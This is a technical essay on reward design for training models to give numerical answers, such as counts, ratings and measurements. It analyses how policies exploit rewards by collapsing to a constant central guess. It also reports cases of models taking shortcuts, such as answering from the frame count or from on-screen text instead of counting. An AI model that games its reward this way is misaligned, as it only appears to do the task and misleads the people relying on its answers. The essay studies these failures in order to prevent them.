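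A second part of the reward measures how much the predicted and correct boxes overlap, after representing each as a bell-shaped hill. This part is easier to exploit. By calculation, a central box would average about 0.04 if it were the size of the button and about 0.17 if it were half as wide and half as high as the screen. Both are far below the full reward of 1. Tang and colleagues report that their trained model found the right element in 47.5% of tasks on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software. No fixed box could reach that accuracy.

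### Random tolerances

Designers who cannot decide on one tolerance can average over many. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, imagine drawing the tolerance at random and define the reward as the probability that it is at least as large as the error. If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with mean T, an error of e earns

$$P(\text{tolerance}\ge e)=\int_e^\infty \frac{1}{T}e^{-t/T}\,dt=e^{-e/T}$$

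The training run does not have to sample tolerances, because the formula already gives the reward averaged over them. Every reduction in error raises the reward, and the reward does not drop suddenly at the edge of a tolerance window.

Smoothness alone does not make averaging unprofitable. The linear counting reward is also a random tolerance, with the tolerance drawn evenly between 0% and 100% of the true count, and always answering "10" earned 0.651 under it. What matters is how wide the tolerances are. For normally distributed targets and a solver whose errors are half their spread, the exponential version gives these average rewards:

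| Mean tolerance T | Constant answer | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.5σ | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| σ | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 2σ | 0.70 | 0.83 |

With a random tolerance, the solver's lead never exceeds about 0.19, whereas a well-chosen fixed tolerance gives it a lead of 0.32. A random tolerance therefore gives a weaker average incentive to leave the centre, but it provides some signal at every distance. The linear counting reward has a similar tradeoff, and it trained the best counter of the three that Li's team compared.

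Cai and colleagues trained language models to write programs that solve differential equations from physics. A program that crashes or returns output in the wrong shape gets no reward. For other programs, the reward has two exponential factors, one based on the error against a reference solution and the other on how far the output violates the equation.

That second factor could have favoured a trivial answer if it simply rewarded small violations, because a field of zeros satisfies many such equations perfectly. Cai and colleagues instead compare the size of the output's violation with the size of the reference solution's violation, which is never quite zero on a computer's grid. Output earns no extra reward for satisfying the equation better than the reference does.

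Models trained with the complete reward scored 8 to 13 percentage points higher than those rewarded only for valid programs, and their normalised error was 38% lower. This shows that grading accuracy helps, but the experiment did not compare a random tolerance with a fixed one. The models were also writing programs, so they could not use a central number as a shortcut.

### More credit for rare good answers

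Random thresholds can also enter through the advantage, with the reward left alone. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the average of a reward between 0 and 1 equals the probability of exceeding a threshold t, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead:

$$J=\int_0^1 \log P(r>t)\,dt$$

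The logarithm gives more weight to thresholds that the policy rarely exceeds. In a group of rollouts, each threshold has one unit of credit, divided equally among the rollouts that exceed it, so the only rollout to exceed a high threshold gets the whole unit.

This can remove a misleading push towards the centre. Suppose the correct answer is 16, the reward is 1 − |error|/12 with a floor of 0, and the policy samples 4, 10, 16 and 40. The table compares TailRL's advantages with the ordinary advantages, calculated without division.

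| Answer | Reward | Ordinary advantage | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

The wild guess of 40 would ordinarily give "10" a positive advantage, but under TailRL "10" gains nothing because it shares its credit with the better answer.

In theory, a constant answer can receive an infinite penalty. If it earns 0.6 on some input, its probability of exceeding a threshold of 0.7 is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The best policy that ignores its input must therefore vary its answers. With an exact-match reward, it would give each answer as often as that answer is correct in the dataset. In practice, training uses finite groups, which soften the penalty, and a group of four identical answers still produces no update.

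When trained to make programs run faster, GRPO and a related method collapsed onto copying the original program, Ramasubramanian and colleagues report. Copying is a safe answer, much like a central guess, but it makes the program no faster. The best of 1,024 attempts by the TailRL model ran 7.7 times faster than the original. However, a best-of-many measure favours methods that preserve variety, and it is a poor guide to the quality of a single answer. Giving rare successes extra weight would also amplify lucky guesses and labelling errors.

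### Ranking answers across inputs

All the rewards so far compare an answer with its own target. A ranking reward compares answers to different inputs, and a constant never places one input above another. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, used such a reward to train a model that rates photographs from 1 to 5. The policy samples six ratings for each photograph. For one rating q of photograph i, the training program estimates the probability that i looks better than photograph j:

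$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{q-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+\gamma}}\right)$$

Here μⱼ is the average rating sampled for photograph j, and σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of the ratings sampled for i and j. The small number γ prevents division by zero. The rating earns √p for this pair if human raters preferred i, and √(1 − p) if they preferred j. Its reward is the average of these values over all the other photographs in the batch.

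A constant makes every p equal to 0.5, so it earns √0.5, or about 0.71, on every pair with a clear preference. This is true whether the constant is 1, 3 or 5, so central values have no advantage. A policy that orders every pair correctly and confidently earns 1.

A constant can still outscore a weak policy. Suppose a policy orders 60% of pairs correctly and its ratings hardly vary between samples. It earns 1 on the pairs it gets right and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.60. If its ratings vary enough to lower its confidence to 69%, it earns 0.72 and just beats the constant. The variances in the formula therefore increase the reward for a weak policy whose ratings reflect its uncertainty. Their measured effect was small, though, since fixing them at 1 in one version of the method lowered the average linear correlation with human ratings only from 0.805 to 0.799.

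Wu and colleagues trained their model on one collection of artificially distorted images and tested it on eight others. Its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.777, compared with 0.766 for *Q-Insight*, which was trained with a tolerance reward, and 0.708 for the untrained model. The difference grew when they added a second training collection with ratings from 0 to 100. The ranking model improved to 0.791, while *Q-Insight* fell to 0.759 even after they had converted the ratings to a common scale. A ranking reward depends only on which image is better, so mismatched scales do less harm.

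Hao and colleagues ask their model to put several images in order and to give a value for each. One part of the reward is

$$\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. An arbitrary order earns 0.5 on average. Another part checks that the stated values agree with the stated order, and a third that the list has the right length. A policy could earn full marks on both without looking at the images, by writing a list of rising numbers. Only the comparison with the correct order depends on the images.

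On pairs of photographs judged for beauty, training on ranking alone gave a Kendall correlation of 0.858, compared with 0.821 for the gated accuracy reward and 0.840 for both together. On ages, the combination did best at 0.843, compared with 0.814 for ranking alone and 0.821 for accuracy alone. Training was unstable when all the rewards applied from the start, so Hao and colleagues trained on accuracy first and then added ranking.

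Both ranking rewards are insensitive to the scale of the answers. Adding 1 to every rating leaves the order unchanged. In Wu's formula, shrinking all ratings towards 3 also makes almost no difference if the variation between samples shrinks in proportion. A policy could therefore give ratings of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, which are nearly constant but in perfect order, and lose very little reward. Hao's accuracy reward counters this by tying each rating to its own target.

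### Matching the gaps between ratings

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, try to keep the comparison between inputs without losing the size of the differences. They show that the total squared error of a set of ratings has two parts:

$$\sum_i (s_i-\mu_i)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i<j}\left[(s_i-s_j)-(\mu_i-\mu_j)\right]^2+N(\bar s-\bar\mu)^2$$

Here s is a model's rating, μ is the human rating and N is the number of images. The first part measures errors in the gaps between the images' ratings. The second measures how far the model's ratings are too high or too low on average. If the human ratings are 4, 10 and 16, model ratings of 10, 16 and 22 have the correct gaps but are all 6 too high. Constant ratings of 10 are correct on average, so all their error is in the gaps.

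The *MR-IQA* reward keeps only the gaps. For two images whose predicted gap is wrong by g, a rating earns

$$e^{-g^2/2}$$

averaged over the other images in its group. A constant gets every nonzero gap wrong, but the penalty is mild for ratings that lie close together. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, a constant earns about 0.76, more than under Wu's ranking reward. A model with a correlation of 0.93 and correctly scaled ratings earns about 0.95.

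Even so, when the researchers trained the same models with three different rewards, the gap reward did best. The table gives the average linear correlation with human ratings over six image collections, then the average rank correlation.

| Model | Tolerance | Ranking | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.817 / 0.805 | 0.776 / 0.792 | 0.831 / 0.810 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.801 / 0.784 | 0.791 / 0.787 | 0.823 / 0.807 |
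| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.801 / 0.790 | 0.743 / 0.784 | 0.815 / 0.797 |

The tolerance run on the largest model used its original settings, so that row is not a strict comparison. With the ranking reward, the linear correlation is lower than the rank correlation for two of the three models. A uniform shift or stretch of the ratings does not change linear correlation, so this pattern suggests that the ranking models spaced their ratings unevenly. The pattern is not inevitable, since Wu and colleagues' own model had a higher linear correlation than rank correlation.

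Two pairs of images from *MR-IQA* show how these rewards differ in practice. Human raters scored the images in one pair 3.75 and 3.35. The model trained with a tolerance of 0.35 scored both 3.67, close enough to earn full reward on each. This model is far from collapse, but it is still averaging on a small scale.

In the other pair, from a collection the models had not trained on, the human ratings were 2.96 and 2.32. The tolerance and ranking models each rated both items 3.83. The gap-trained model gave 4.10 and 3.50, so its gap of 0.60 was close to the human gap of 0.64, but both ratings were more than a point too high. These hand-picked examples illustrate the drawback of leaving the overall level out of the reward. Anyone who needs accurate individual ratings has to correct the level, for instance by subtracting the model's average error on a labelled sample.

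### Scoring the samples as a set

The distribution-aware reward of Park and colleagues stays with a single input but scores all of its sampled answers together. It comes from the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers. For every threshold z, a forecaster states the probability F(z) that the answer will be at most z. The score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all thresholds:

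$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\right)^2dz=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

The indicator is 1 when the correct answer y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The two forms agree because the expected distance from X to y is the integral of F(z) below y plus the integral of 1 − F(z) above y, while half the expected distance between X and X′ is the integral of F(z)(1 − F(z)) over all z. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the integral of F(z)² below y plus the integral of (1 − F(z))² above y, and these integrands are the squared differences between F(z) and the indicator.

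Lower scores are better, so the reward for a set of K samples reverses the sign:

$$R=-\frac1K\sum_k|p_k-y|+\frac1{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_l|p_k-p_l|$$

Each sample then receives credit equal to R for the whole set minus R for the set without it.

If the target is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8, their distances from the target average 2. The second term is 20/18, or 1.11, so the reward for the whole set is −0.89. The table shows the effect of removing each sample in turn.

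| Sample | Squared-error reward | R without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

The sample 8 is the worst answer by squared error, but in the set it earns as much credit as 4 because it is the only sample above the target. Both earn more than the average credit of 0.28 and 3 earns less, so GRPO makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. If all three samples were the same, each would earn zero credit because removing one would change nothing.

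When an input has one definite answer, the reward is highest if every sample equals that answer. During training, though, samples on both sides of the target can cancel each other's errors when the evaluation averages them. On one task, the share of inputs with samples on both sides was 53.6% under this reward, compared with 37.7% under squared error.

### What the new reward improved

Park and colleagues compared the rewards on five datasets. In two, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted a program's running time or memory use from its code, and in the other three it predicted a chemical property of a molecule. They measured coverage, the share of targets that fall inside a range meant to contain 90% of them. Averaged over the five datasets, coverage missed 90% by 42 percentage points with a squared-error reward and by 3 points with the distribution-aware one. Coverage can exceed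 90% by at most 10 points, so the squared-error model's ranges were mostly far too narrow, even after a statistical correction that every method received.

Predictions also improved, though by less. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for running time and from 0.92 to 0.96 for memory use. Supervised training had reached 0.61 and 0.93. With four samples per input, the correlation for running time was only 0.59, and with eight it was 0.65. The push-up runs used four, so they might have gained little from this reward without more sampling.

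Rewarding variety directly did not have the same effect. On running time, adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward gave a correlation of 0.59, and adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness in the model's output, gave 0.52. Diversity bonuses had also failed to prevent collapse in the human-choice study. The variance bonus did help on one chemical property, the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water. It reduced the typical error from 2.56 to 2.39, close to the distribution-aware reward's 2.36.

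This reward preserves variation among samples for the same input. The squared-error models had very little of this variation, though their answers still changed with the input. On memory use, repeated samples for the same program had a standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, compared with about 300 under the new reward. The same squared-error model still had a rank correlation of 0.92 across programs. These experiments therefore show that the reward corrects overconfident sampling, but none of them started from a policy that gave every input the same answer.

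A policy could also earn much of the new reward without reading its input. Suppose the targets 4, 10 and 16 are equally common. Always answering 10 gives an average score of 4, where lower is better, while drawing 4, 10 or 16 at random for every input gives 2.67. The best policy that ignores its input now samples from the marginal distribution of targets, so its samples no longer repeat a single value. But Park and colleagues' evaluation averages 32 samples per input, and for this policy that average would be close to 10 every time.

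## Changes to the data and the starting model

The reward a policy can earn without reading its input depends on the targets as well as the reward function, so designers can also spread the targets out or remove examples that nobody could solve. Another option is to start reinforcement learning from a model that has already learned some of the task.

### Spreading out the targets

Rebalancing makes common targets count for less. Training can sample rare targets more often, or give each example a weight that falls as its target becomes more common. The first push-up training set had 103 clips with ten repetitions and 54 with eight, so each clip with eight would get 1.9 times the weight of a clip with ten. Under GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a weight on the reward.

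Suppose the correct answers lie between 0 and 100, centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. With a tolerance of 10 points either way, always answering "50" earns about 0.68. If rebalancing spreads the targets evenly over the range, the same answer earns 0.20. In general, for targets spread evenly over a range of length L, a constant whose window fits inside the range earns

$$\frac{2\delta}{L}$$

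Rearranging the targets further cannot lower the 0.20. Five windows of width 20 cover the whole range, so at least one must contain at least a fifth of the targets, and a policy can score on all of those by answering with the centre of that window every time.

Rebalancing does change which constants do well under a tolerance reward. Every answer from 10 to 90 now earns the same 0.20, so the reward no longer favours the middle. Under squared error the middle still wins, because the expected error of a constant c is

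$$\frac{L^2}{12}+\left(c-\text{midpoint}\right)^2$$

Always answering "50" now has an average squared error of 833 instead of 100, but every other constant answer has a larger error. The three inputs in the worked GRPO update were already balanced, with correct answers of 4, 10 and 16, and the update still favoured "10".

With generous partial credit, rebalancing the data may achieve little. If the push-up counts were spread evenly from 6 to 30, always answering "10" would earn 0.57 under the proportional reward, compared with 0.651 on the original clips, but always answering "15" would earn 0.61. The best constant answer would move from 10 to 15, and its reward would fall by only 0.04.

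### Smoothing the weights

Weights based on exact frequencies can be erratic, because a target that happens to be rare in a small dataset gets a large weight, as do any labelling errors. In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed smoothing the frequencies over neighbouring targets for supervised training. Clips of nine and ten repetitions look much alike, so examples of one also help a model learn the other.

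In the push-up data, 68 clips had nine repetitions, so weights based on exact frequencies would give each of them 1.51 times the weight of a clip with ten. Smoothing would lower this ratio to 1.20 if half of each smoothed frequency came from the repetition count itself and a quarter from each neighbouring count.

*DISCO Balances the Scales*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning with GRPO, weights each example by its domain and difficulty. Its training sets are unbalanced, with too many questions of one kind, such as mathematics problems or film reviews. It does not weight numerical targets, so it is only indirect evidence about central answers.

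In *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Du, Song and Li (2026) work with unbalanced numerical targets but change the reward instead of the weights. They argue that pointwise rewards still pull predictions towards common values. Their method puts each sampled answer in a list with the policy's average answers to the other inputs in the batch. The reward is the concordance correlation coefficient between this list and the correct answers.

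Suppose the targets are 4, 10 and 16, and the policy's answers average 10 on all three inputs. On the input whose target is 16, sampling "11" earns 0.16, "10" earns 0 and "9" earns −0.16. The signs are reversed on the input whose target is 4, and all three answers earn 0 on the middle input. The rewards for each answer therefore sum to zero over the three inputs, so the policy has no incentive to move towards the centre if it cannot tell the inputs apart, and an incentive to move its answers outwards if it can.

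Du and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: two estimating age from a face, one predicting a film's rating from its poster, and one estimating bone age from an X-ray of a child's hand. They report consistent improvements over supervised training, especially for targets with few training examples. Their plots show predictions bunched around common values after supervised training and more spread out under the new reward.

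The training data kept their natural imbalance, but the test sets were roughly balanced. Balanced tests show how well a model handles rare targets, but users whose cases are mostly common could see a different average error.

### Correcting the base rates

A model trained on evenly spread targets learns a uniform prior over them. On data where some targets are much more common, it will predict the rare ones too often whenever the input is unclear.

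Bayes' rule can correct this if the base rates in use are known. For each possible answer y to an input x,

$$P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)\propto P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of 10-repetition and 20-repetition clips assigns a blurred clip a 40% probability of "10" and a 60% probability of "20". In users' uploads, 10 repetitions are four times as common as 20. Multiplying 0.4 by 4 and 0.6 by 1 gives 1.6 and 0.6, so the corrected probability of "10" is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%. The best answer under squared error falls from 16 to 12.7. Without the correction, the most probable answer would be "20", which is right for only 27% of such clips.

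Training on a much wider, even spread of targets can greatly increase error when inputs are hard to read. If the reading errors vary as much as the targets do in use, the best answer is halfway between the reading and the mean. A model trained on the wider spread has learned almost no shrinkage toward the mean, so it answers close to its raw reading and has about twice the squared error of the best answer.

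The correction assumes that clips with a given count look the same in training and in use. It also needs a probability for each possible answer, which a policy may no longer provide after reinforcement learning. If training has made the policy answer "20" every time, the estimated probability of "10" is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 4.

Balanced MSE, a supervised method from 2022, uses the same rule in the opposite direction. The model learns a prediction suited to balanced data. During training, the method adjusts this prediction for the frequencies in the unbalanced training set before comparing it with the target.

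### Inputs that contain the answer

Rebalancing cannot help with a clip whose frames don't show the repetitions. Training on such a clip can only reward guessing, and the policy can then start guessing on clips where it could have learned to count.

Designers therefore have to check the input as the model receives it. *PushupBench* had required at least two frames per repetition from the start, yet many of the clips that passed were still too fast. Both frames can show the person halfway up or down and look almost the same. The model also received at most 112 frames per clip, so a two-minute clip with 60 repetitions would fall below two frames per repetition even if the original video were clear.

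A higher frame rate doesn't always help. When the researchers doubled the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from five to ten frames per second, exact accuracy fell slightly, from 42.1% to 40.5%. The number of frames also shouldn't reveal the answer, so they switched to a fixed frame rate after their model had learned to answer by halving the frame count.

Examples that a model cannot solve by the intended method also reward other shortcuts. In the early push-up run, rollouts that relied on text on the screen were right 15.4% of the time on clips with 31 to 50 repetitions, compared with 0.4% for the other rollouts. The researchers removed 105 videos with such clues.

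People can help identify unreadable examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, tested models and people on reading values from charts without printed numbers. Answers within 2% of the true value counted as correct. People got 79% right overall but only 52% on real charts that combined several chart types, so many of those charts may not support an answer that precise.

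Another method is to filter examples by letting the model try each one several times. For reinforcement learning, the chart researchers kept 3,400 examples that their model had answered both correctly and incorrectly at least once. This removes examples that are already easy and those the model fails every time.

This filter can fail when guesses are often correct. Suppose a model answers "10" to 30% of unreadable clips and "23" to 1% of them. With eight attempts under exact match, an unreadable clip has a 94% chance of passing the filter if its correct count is 10, but only an 8% chance if it is 23. The filter would mostly keep unreadable clips whose correct count matches the model's most frequent guess. The chart study's 2% tolerance makes lucky guesses less likely, but a loose tolerance would make the problem worse.

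Consistent failure doesn't prove that an example is unreadable either. Khoshnoodi and Bargal estimated repetitions more accurately from a model's internal state than from its answers, so the internal state held some information about the counts that was missing from the answers. Designers should retest discarded examples as the policy improves, and check whether people shown the same frames can answer the doubtful ones.

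### Supervised training first

Supervised training shows the model the correct answer, so it can teach answers that the policy would almost never sample and reinforcement learning could therefore seldom reward. If this training makes the policy's attempts better than a central guess, reinforcement learning can favour them from the first step.

The sampled answers have to be good enough individually. Suppose supervised training has taught a model exactly the right probabilities for each input. Its sampled answer and the correct answer are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared error is

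$$2\,E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

A sample from the targets' conditional distribution has, on average, twice the squared error of the conditional mean. Such samples beat the best constant only if the inputs explain more than half of the variance in the targets. Below that level, the constant earns more at first, though GRPO can still improve the policy by moving its samples closer to the conditional mean for each input. Before starting reinforcement learning, designers should compare individual samples with the best constant, because averaging the samples first can hide this problem.

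Supervised training can also teach central answers. It usually scores each piece of a written number as a separate category, as Du and colleagues point out, so a small error can produce the same loss as a large one. When inputs are unreadable, it teaches the model to reproduce the distribution of typical answers.

### With and without a supervised start

The chart study compared supervised training, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence. It used 68,500 worked examples for the supervised stage. The table shows the percentage of answers within 2% of the true value.

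| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| Supervised only | 50.2 | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.6 | 64.8 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 60.1 | 66.0 |

The supervised start added 3.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one. On the 352 real charts, it lowered the smaller model's correct answers from 200 to 193 and raised the larger model's from 193 to 212. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

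The improvement over no training also depends on the prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% when it answered directly, about the same as after both stages of training. Asking for written reasoning had lowered its score, and training may have partly reversed that drop. The paper's appendix describes the benchmark as the source of the training examples. Both training sets are larger than the benchmark, but they may overlap with the test questions.

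Zhang and colleagues did not measure collapse in the chart models, and their reward gave the models little incentive to collapse. The reward fell to zero at an error of 2%, so for values spread evenly between 0 and 100, even the best constant answer would earn only about 0.01 on average. The models could also read many charts before training. The experiment therefore shows that supervised training can help, but it is a weak test of whether that training prevents averaging.

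*World2VLM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about how a scene changes when a camera moves. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 46.8 after supervised training, then to 52.1 after GRPO. When the training images came from a different generator, the scores after the two stages were 50.3 and 52.6. No model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, so these scores don't show what supervised training contributed to the GRPO stage.

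One of the training tasks was to estimate how far the camera had moved. The researchers balanced the 1,000 reinforcement learning examples by type of task and source of images, but did not report balancing the distances. The reward for distance was also lenient, with full credit for errors up to 0.5 metres and partial credit for errors up to 5 metres. Even if the distances had been spread evenly from 0 to 6 metres, always answering "3 metres" would have earned 77% of the credit for distance on average, provided the direction was right.

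*World2VLM* did not measure collapse either. In two examples of depth estimation, GRPO changed one answer from 10.5 metres to 5.1 (the true depth was 5.4) and the other from 0.6 to 1.5 (the true depth was 1.8). Both answers became more accurate and less extreme. Two examples are too few to tell whether the model had learned to judge depth better or to avoid extreme answers.

*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on numerical prediction. They trained small networks to write numbers digit by digit on 100 datasets, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning, using the negative squared error as the reward. When the prediction was the median of 128 samples per input, ReMax, a method that compares each sample with the policy's most likely answer, raised the average R² from 0.612 to 0.646. GRPO raised it to 0.625.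 In a separate test where GRPO did much worse than ReMax, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation closed most of the gap.

An average R² of 0.646 rules out constant answers across the datasets as a whole, though a few individual models could have collapsed. On one dataset the researchers examined, the randomness of the output for a given input fell by more than half, but this is not evidence of a constant answer. Every reinforcement learning run began with supervised training, so the study cannot show how reinforcement learning would have turned out without it.

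Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict the memory use of Python programs. After reinforcement learning, its rank correlation was 0.97, but its R² was only 0.08. The model ordered the programs very well but made large errors on the original scale, perhaps because a few programs used far more memory than the rest. The low R² could also mean that its predictions were too close together, but neither measure shows how much they varied.
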